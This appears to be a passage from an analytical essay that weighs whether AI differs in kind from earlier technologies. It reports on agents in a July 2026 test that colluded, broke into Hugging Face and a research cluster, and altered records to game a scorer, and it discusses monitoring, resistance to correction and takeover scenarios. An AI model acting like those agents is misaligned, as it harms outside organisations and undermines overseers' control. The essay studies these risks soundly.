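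A technology can improve quickly and still be quite ordinary. The cost of reading a human genome halved roughly once a year, from around $100 million in 2001 to little more than $1,000 by about 2015. This transformed biology, but sequencing machines remained tools that people directed.

It is also not enough for a machine to overtake people. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, who then argued for two decades that a person and a computer playing together were stronger than a computer alone. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had stopped contributing anything by about 2013. The example is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI should be compared with people using AI, because it shows that the person in such a team can become superfluous. It is also a problem for the fourth premise. Chess programs are now far better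 than any human player, but the change stayed within chess, because a chess program can only make moves on a board and does not help anyone design better computers.

A defender could fairly answer that the fourth premise concerns most intellectual work, not one game. But "match humans" can mean two things, and the argument fails if it uses the easier meaning in the third premise and the more demanding one in the fourth. The easier meaning is that AI does most intellectual tasks as well as a person when somebody sets the task and judges the result. This makes the third premise easier to believe, but people still decide what to do and whether to accept the outcome, as they do with other tools. The more demanding meaning is strong AGI in the sense of the Asterisk statement, a system that learns, adapts and works on its own as well as the best people. The fourth premise is then nearly true by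 definition, but the third requires abilities that agents lacked in the open-ended tests.

So besides rapid gains, the argument needs a mechanism by which more capability changes the nature of the technology. The two main candidates are self-improvement, which could carry AI research past a threshold like uranium's critical mass, and independent action, in which the machine rather than a person chooses what to do.

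Neither mechanism requires AI to match humans across most intellectual work. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody outside the companies knows how much of AI development is open-ended research and how much is raising well-defined scores, which agents already do well. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers in July 2026, the same summer that the CRUX agents could not write a publishable paper.

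## AI that helps to build better AI

AI systems now do part of the work of designing AI systems. Electricity powered the lights and lathes that engineers used to build better generators, but it did none of the designing. Many researchers think AI's role in its own design is the strongest reason to consider it different in kind, because that role could give AI research the threshold that rapid gains alone do not.

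The argument dates from 1965. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken German codes with Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

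The weak step in Good's argument is from "could design a better machine" to an explosion. Suppose the first successor is 10% better than the original, the next 5% better than that, the next 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. The machines would keep improving forever, but none would ever be more than about 21% better than the original. An explosion requires gains that stay the same size or grow, and the definition of the machine doesn't guarantee that. Good also assumed more than the argument needs. A machine that was excellent at AI research would be enough to start the process, even if it was hopeless at law.

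### The invention of a method of invention

Economists have a milder idea that doesn't require a machine to improve itself. In his 1957 study of how hybrid corn spread among American farmers, Zvi Griliches called it the invention of a method of inventing, because breeders could repeat the same procedure to produce good varieties for each region's soil and climate. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), arguing that deep learning might change how scientists make discoveries in many fields. For example, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, saved biologists years of laboratory work without making AI any better.

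AI has predecessors under this milder claim. The microscope revealed cells and bacteria, which changed medicine, botany and brewing. But it did little to improve the design of microscopes, which advanced mainly through better glass and a better theory of light.

The computer is a harder case for anyone who thinks AI is unique, because computers helped to design better computers. By the 1980s chips had too many parts for engineers to lay out by hand, so they used software running on one generation of chips to lay out the next. Chips improved enormously over half a century, but at a fairly steady rate, without runaway acceleration. Anyone who expects AI to cause such acceleration has to explain why it would differ from computers.

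### A simple model of the feedback

Let r now be the number of times AI capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the AI research done so far, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Capability here means how much AI research the systems can do in a month.

For capability to double, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it. But if AI does all the research, it also works twice as fast after each doubling. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the change in the time each doubling takes:

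2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r).

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take this long:

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total for all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 180 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 63 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 41 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 31 |

So r = 1 is a threshold, like k = 1 in a lump of uranium. AI keeps improving when r is below 1, but each doubling takes longer than the last, while above 1 each takes less time. In the model, r = 2 gives infinitely many doublings in 41 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point as researchers used up the improvements that physics and mathematics allow.

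The table also shows why the threshold would be hard to detect when r is close to it. The second doubling takes about 14 months at r = 0.8 and about 11 at r = 1.2, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. Being above the threshold doesn't by itself make progress explosive. At r = 1.2, ten doublings take a little over six years, compared with ten years at a constant pace. A sudden explosion needs either a much higher r or a very short first doubling. The first doubling could be short, since a company that automated its research might go from a few thousand researchers to the equivalent of hundreds of thousands almost at once.

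### What is known about r

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence against runaway progress. They divided the rate of progress in several fields by the number of researchers in each. Across the American economy, progress per researcher had halved about every 13 years. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

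Ideas can get much harder to find even while r is well above 1. For the economy as a whole, the figures imply an r of about a third, because doubling productivity takes roughly an eightfold increase in cumulative research. But for chips, the same data imply an r of about 5. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times.

Progress in chips did not explode because people did most of the research. A chip with twice as many transistors did not do the work of twice as many engineers, so the industry had to hire more engineers. The feedback in the model needs both a high r and machines that can replace the researchers. Computers met only the first condition, and AI will differ from them in this respect if it meets both.

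Nobody knows r well for AI itself, and the best available estimates fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some others, with wide margins of error. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a middle estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 40% less time.

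### Limits on computing power and experiments

In the simple model, research is all thinking. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training AI models, which takes chips, electricity and time. If the number of researchers doubles and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run half as many experiments.

Suppose that doubling the number of researchers without adding chips multiplies the rate of research by 2^a, where a is less than 1. Progress then speeds up only if a × r is above 1. If a is 0.5, an r of 1.2 is no longer enough, and successive doublings take 12, 15 and 19 months. Predicting an explosion therefore requires knowing a as well as r.

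Estimates vary widely of how much AI must speed up researchers to double the overall rate of AI progress. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling its own rate would require about ten times the productivity boost it was observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes that to mean making staff about 40 times faster and argues that 5 times would probably be enough, while the AI Futures Project's model gives about 8. If the relationship is a simple power law, an explosion would require r to exceed 5.3 on Anthropic's figure, 3 on the AI Futures Project's and 2.3 on Redwood's. These thresholds are probably too high, because part of AI's overall progress comes from buying more chips, which faster researchers do not affect. But they are far enough apart that the same r could mean an explosion on one estimate and a fizzle on another.

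Chips may limit research less than this. A more efficient training method reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments over time. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments. But a method that works in a small model often fails in a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to test it in a large model, which takes a lot of computing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists chip manufacturing and the growth of the electricity grid among the things that could stall progress, although the company thinks a stall is unlikely.

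### What happened inside the laboratories in 2026

According to the same essay, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's systems in May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also regularly tests Claude by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

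Most of these figures measure quantities of work and are weak evidence about the pace of progress. Anthropic admits that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considered how other work could limit the gain in research. If coding used to take half of everyone's time, and each idea needed a fixed amount of code, then even instantaneous coding could only double the output of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now write more code for each idea, including some that nobody would have bothered to write before.

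In March, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI, and the median answer was 4 times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging how much they help.

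Two of Anthropic's results concern research more directly. In one, agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they narrowed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing, and designed all the experiments themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, which is the difficulty with cheap experiments.

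The other result concerns judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview, released five months later. Since Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong, 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise from 51% is more informative. It is evidence against the idea that only humans will ever have good judgement, though the CRUX agents' failures a few months later show that AI judgement still needed to improve a lot.

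In September Anthropic began publishing regular figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. By August Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and collaborated on more than 90%, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). None of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time. These figures show how quickly Anthropic was handing work over to AI, but they don't measure how quickly the research was progressing.

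METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI development. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from August to October, with access to internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help. Taken literally, that means the models would have improved at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

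The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

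Even so, this is the best evidence yet that AI speeds up AI research, and several well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The finding also makes Anthropic's figure of 40 times look too pessimistic, unless its staff became ten times as productive between spring and autumn.

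It is less clear that the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the pace could double whether r is above or below 1, because research effort jumps when AI first joins a human workforce. If effort then went back to growing at its old rate, the speed-up would fade as the stock of past research caught up. Only a pace that kept rising without a matching rise in chips or staff would show that the loop was sustaining itself. The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before, for a different reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time of the turn to reinforcement learning.

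Anthropic has committed to a definition of "dramatic" acceleration, which makes the claim easier to test. As Cotra describes it, overall progress must be at, or about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's own research must plausibly be the cause. The company told investors in November that it might imminently reach this point. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks it already has. METR judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

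### Automating tasks and making progress

Narayanan replies that automating research tasks is not the same as speeding up research. He and Kapoor argued this about science in general in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). Scientists published roughly 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet by most measures progress has been steady or has slowed. If the bottleneck is deciding which ideas deserve attention, tools that produce more papers may only add to the number waiting to be assessed.

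The arithmetic of bottlenecks supports this. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its former time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the job would go only five times faster. Anthropic replies that a researcher who spends all day on the remaining part can steer far more work than before. That is true, and a fivefold speedup would be a great change, but the job can't go any faster than that unless AI takes over the remaining part too.

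METR's report partly answers Narayanan because it estimates how quickly the models themselves improved, which counting code or papers cannot show. But it measured progress on well-defined tasks, a limitation that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan find in most tests of self-improvement. AI could still drive its own improvement if building better AI consists mostly of tasks that a computer can mark.

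Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July, that the normal-technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He takes the possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, partly because organisations change too slowly for any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

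This is a reasonable position, and it makes the dispute with those who expect an explosion empirical. But if the discontinuity is a threshold, the years before it will look normal, so the framework's success so far is weak evidence that it will keep succeeding. Kapoor and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they want to run frequent open-ended tests partly to get early warning.

### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's longer forecast

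Early in 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a widely followed podcast, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel had long argued that models learn too poorly on the job to replace most workers. On 13 November Patel (2026) revised that forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicting that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

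Mathematics was a large part of the reason. AI went from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, in 88 hours. Patel agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that AI has shown little sign yet of asking deep new questions or opening new fields. But mathematicians want understanding, so such questions matter more to them than a long list of proofs, while AI companies want whatever makes a model train better and often don't care why it works. Patel therefore expects a tireless search through combinations of known ideas to be even more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Its main ingredient, a method called attention, was in use well before then, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have put the design together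 two years earlier.

Patel's analogy is a good answer to anyone who says that AI needs genius to improve itself. It is a weaker answer to the problem of experiments, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing a training method at full size can take thousands of chips for weeks. The analogy works best for ideas that researchers can test in small models.

Ege Erdil, who helped produce the 2024 estimates of r and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about this. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on 27 November, Patel (2026) asked Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project how soon they expected superintelligence. Erdil mainly doubted whether better AI could keep getting so much more out of a fixed pool of chips and data that the loop would run through many factors of ten before dying out.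 He put the chance of that over the next three years at 10–20%, and the median date for full automation at 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027.

The evidence from 2026 gives stronger support to Patel's view that AI will soon do most of the work of AI research than to the further claim that AI will then match the best experts in every field. The further claim requires AI to keep improving AI even when chips are scarce, and no published measurement shows this happening. Erdil's forecast, with a median of 2040, allows for this uncertainty, but it also includes a chance of up to one in five that the explosion happens within three years. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not far apart, and that people need a plan for what would follow whichever probability is right.

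## Systems that act on their own, and mistakes that cannot be undone

If AI only answered questions, people could respond to a dangerous jump in its abilities by asking fewer of them. But companies now build AI to act, and many researchers think this is what makes it unlike earlier machines. Their argument is roughly that earlier technologies did nothing without a user, while an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal. Yoshua Bengio regards this agency as the main source of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley add that training can give an agent goals its makers never intended. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a capable agent with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on making AI do what people intend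 and now sits on the board of its foundation, warns that people could lose control permanently. If that happened, they could not learn from the failure the way they learned from failures with boilers, aircraft and drugs.

### Tools and agents

A person using a tool chooses each action, whereas a person using an agent chooses a goal and the system picks an action, checks the result and picks the next one. Many systems fall in between, depending on how many choices they make between human checks. A navigation app chooses the whole route, but the driver can ignore it at every junction. An AI agent may make thousands of choices while its user is asleep.

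Sceptics reply that talk of an AI's goals treats a tool as a person, and some of the language does invite this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind today's AI, speaks of creating new "beings" that will soon be much smarter than people. But the argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious or wanting anything as people do. A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but its opponent is still wise to assume that the program will defend it. Here, a system has a goal if it finds another route to the same result when something blocks the first. Morris's 1988 program had no goal in this sense, because it could not devise a new way in.

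AI also doesn't have to be built to act on its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate how likely various answers are, without pursuing goals of its own. So AI could be extremely capable and still be a tool. The difficulty is commercial, because customers who get a good plan from an AI system usually want the system to carry it out too.

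### Things that already act without direction

Some earlier technologies also acted without a user. In 1935 Australian researchers brought about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles, but their descendants spread across northern Australia and now probably number over 200 million. Nobody knows how to remove them. The toads have even adapted, in a way. Those at the front of the invasion have evolved longer legs, though this took about 70 years.

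Microbes spread faster, and engineered ones can surprise their makers. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile. The new virus killed mice instead, including many vaccinated ones. That virus stayed in the laboratory, but in 1995 a natural rabbit virus spread from a test site on an island off South Australia to the mainland, where it killed millions of rabbits.

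Trading programs act within fractions of a second. On 6 May 2010 they helped drive American share prices down by several per cent in a few minutes. A five-second pause in one futures market was enough to stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. The episode was mostly reversible because an exchange can halt its market and undo trades made there, but no one has that power over the whole internet.

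Corporations are the closest precedent for systems that act on their own, because they make plans, pursue goals that differ from the public's and resist regulators. The East India Company began as a trading venture in 1600, came to rule much of India with its own army, and lost power to the British government only in 1858. So societies can eventually bring a powerful agent under control, but this may come too late for many of the people it harms.

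But corporations are made up of people, who think at human speed and can refuse, resign or talk to a newspaper. With AI, an organisation with no people in it could plan like a company and act as fast as a trading program. Its members may also be copies of one model, and copies tend to share the same faults. A firm with a thousand employees, by contrast, will usually have a few who object to a crime, partly because they grew up differently.

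### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI's agents, whose attack was mentioned earlier, are the best-documented example of such an organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. An agent had to exploit a known weakness in a program and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

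The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of them left a message where other agents could find it. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster.

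They seem to have wanted only to pass the test. Within four hours they could produce the flag for any task (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had read the paper describing the test, and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had got the flag in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they got the flag, so the attack did not raise their scores.

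Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". A different agent stopped because its instructions did not cover harming an outside company, then resumed when another posted "GO".

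OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later, Fortune (2026) reported. One of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages as early as late May. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what was happening, and the tests resumed after engineers rebuilt the affected system.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, according to McKerchar of the security company Sophos. Anthropic's instructions had described a fictional target and told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during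 testing* (2026). The incidents were therefore closer to accidents than to disobedience. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and at that rate a million runs would include about 43 such runs. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, The Decoder reports.

The investigation of the OpenAI attack had limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days on the premises, could not run the main model involved, and had so much to read that they had to leave much of it to AI. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators examined and could remove non-public information, although they say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

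Even so, the incident shows that AI agents can act together in ways nobody intended. The agents also had a goal in the sense defined above, because after OpenAI closed off their routes to each other and to the internet in early July, agents found new ones within days. But this was not a lasting loss of control. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and locked the main model away. Many agents aimed to alter the records of their actions to fool the scorer, and about 7% of those in the investigators' sample succeeded in altering them in small tests. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Agents trying to escape human control would have focused much more on people.

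### Goals that nobody chose

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers to strengthen whatever scored well, and nobody writes down the resulting goals or can read them off afterwards. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food was rich in energy. People now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

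OpenAI's findings fit this account. In a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their environment, and training rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI wanted a model that was good at its tasks, but the resulting model also tended to look for ways to pass without doing them as intended.

It is less certain that such faults will become catastrophic. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI trying to escape in the lab is nowhere near succeeding today, and that the danger lies in making systems with such drives smarter. His argument assumes that the faults will persist as systems improve. OpenAI says that cheating has become more complex as models have become more capable, which supports Soares. But developers can train against the faults they find, and OpenAI is now rewarding models for recognising a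 broken task and stopping. Nobody yet knows whether such training removes the underlying tendency or only the examples developers catch.

### Whether better deployment is enough

McKerchar describes the OpenAI incident as more about containment than about an attacker, and thinks ordinary security principles still determine how such cases turn out. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, similarly separates what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. On this view, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, control depends mainly on how people deploy AI, and a bad outcome is as much evidence about the owner as about the machine.

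There is good evidence for this. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup can make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also estimates that its current monitoring, in which software reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

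That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. Monitoring also worked well on these agents partly because they did not seem to hide their reasoning. And a hundredfold reduction in risk per agent would be cancelled out if people ran a hundred times as many agents, which could happen quickly. The larger problem is that good deployment depends on organisations, and OpenAI missed a warning in May although it had more reason than almost anyone to notice it. Relying on such precautions also means accepting that AI differs in part from other machines, which don't have to be kept off the internet in case they look for help there.

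### Why an agent might resist correction

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Russell and three colleagues also worked out when a machine would accept correction. Suppose a robot's only aim is to benefit its owner, and it is considering an action worth U to the owner, where U may be negative. The robot can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the owner decide. If the owner judges correctly, they will stop harmful actions and allow the rest, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

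If the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6, so the robot should wait. If the robot is 99.9% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.98 and waiting 9.99, so even a slight delay would outweigh the benefit of asking. The robot is willing to accept correction because it is uncertain about what the owner wants.

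The result is elegant, but Russell's robot waits only because it cares about the owner's interests. The July agents were pursuing a score. Many of them recognised that their makers would not want them to attack Hugging Face, so uncertainty was not the problem. The agent that paused and then obeyed another agent's "GO" failed differently, because it was willing to wait for permission but took it from the wrong party.

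An off switch may also be useless if people disagree about pressing it. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and play groups with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might be unable to tell whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. No agent in the July incident is known to have tried anything like this, so this part of the argument rests on what more capable systems might do.

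### Learning from a first serious failure

Many technologies became safe only after they had killed people. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58, and the state responded with boiler rules that led to a national engineering code. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and a year later Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. After two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and varied the pressure until it cracked, which showed that the metal had fatigued.

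People could learn these lessons because most of society was unharmed, the evidence remained intact, and the next boiler or airliner was similar enough for the lessons to apply. AI could weaken all of these conditions. An agent can alter its records, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out having missed subtler changes than the ones they found. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a lesson may concern a system that no longer exists.

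Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, concentrates on the highest-stakes version of the problem. Developers can safely test an AI only where misbehaviour would do limited damage, so they have to trust that its good behaviour will carry over to situations they can't test directly, where it could seize power. An airliner's fuselage behaves the same in a test tank as in the air, but Christiano adds that AI systems already notice when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour.

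The usual answer is many layers of defence. If four safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and they fail independently, only 1 action in 10,000 gets past them all. Independence is a reasonable assumption for worn bolts, but not for an opponent that searches for gaps. Once one agent finds a way through all four layers, it can tell the next thousand agents how to follow, which is roughly what the message board allowed.

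Human hackers also search for gaps and share them, but banks and hospitals usually recover because they keep backups, replace stolen passwords and employ people about as clever as the attackers. The same methods worked in July. For a failure to be irreversible, an AI would have to get past the defences and then keep what it gained while people who knew about it tried to take it back. No AI has done anything close to that.

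The July incidents also support the case for trial and error, because OpenAI responded as a developer should after a failure. The company called the incidents a "warning shot", paused some training and tightened its security. So the claim that society will get no second chance is too strong if it means that the first visible failure will be fatal. A narrower claim still holds, that small failures may teach developers how to prevent small failures but not whether a much more capable system would behave well when it had the chance to win.

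### Christiano's forecast

Christiano thinks such a system could arrive very soon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that for years he expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks the danger Christiano describes is much the same as it would have been in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano puts the chance of this within three years at about even if development continues as fast as possible.

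Paul Christiano, speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies take no precautions that slow them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. Häggström (2026) summarises the takeover scenario in *Timelines are getting crazy short* as the Hugging Face incident on a far larger scale. A swarm of agents takes control of the company that made it, copies itself out, spreads through the internet and overthrows the American government. In the July incident, the agents controlled only one research cluster, and OpenAI began shutting them down the same day.

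If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence built in a hurry would lead to a takeover at least 30% of the time, since 10% is 30% of one third. Combining that 30% with Erdil's 10–20% chance of runaway self-improvement gives a takeover risk of 3–6% over three years, compared with Christiano's estimate of about 50%. Much of the gap therefore comes from how fast each expects AI to improve, which the next year or two should help to settle. The 30% is harder to check because it depends on the arguments about goals and correction, and the July incidents support only the early steps of those arguments.

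Christiano's main proposal is that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) explains that if a company slowed down later because its models had become dangerous, a rival country could steal the models or the methods and race ahead, so slowing down would no longer make anyone safer. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing their security would take months, perhaps a year. He admitted that few people share his view. But the case for better security holds at Erdil's odds as well as at Christiano's, because a company that can't protect its models can't be sure of stopping them. Christiano's higher odds also give a reason to halt the research in the meantime.

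## Why effects can lag behind capabilities

Even if AI becomes as capable as Christiano expects, the effects could take decades to reach most of the economy. This is the main reply to people who conclude from rapid progress that AI is unlike earlier technologies, and it is compatible with most of what they say about the systems themselves. A capability changes how people work only after somebody has built a useful product around it, people have learned to use the product, and organisations have rearranged their work. A better model may do little to speed up the last two steps.

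### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for treating AI as a normal technology depends heavily on the argument that its effects can lag behind its capabilities. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define invention as developing new AI methods and innovation as turning those methods into products. In his slides, Narayanan divides the next stage, diffusion, into early adoption, when individuals start using the products, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and customs change to suit them.

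| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps | Making the product reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising work, laws and norms |

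Benchmarks and economic statistics measure opposite ends of this process, so the first can rise steeply for years while the second hardly move.

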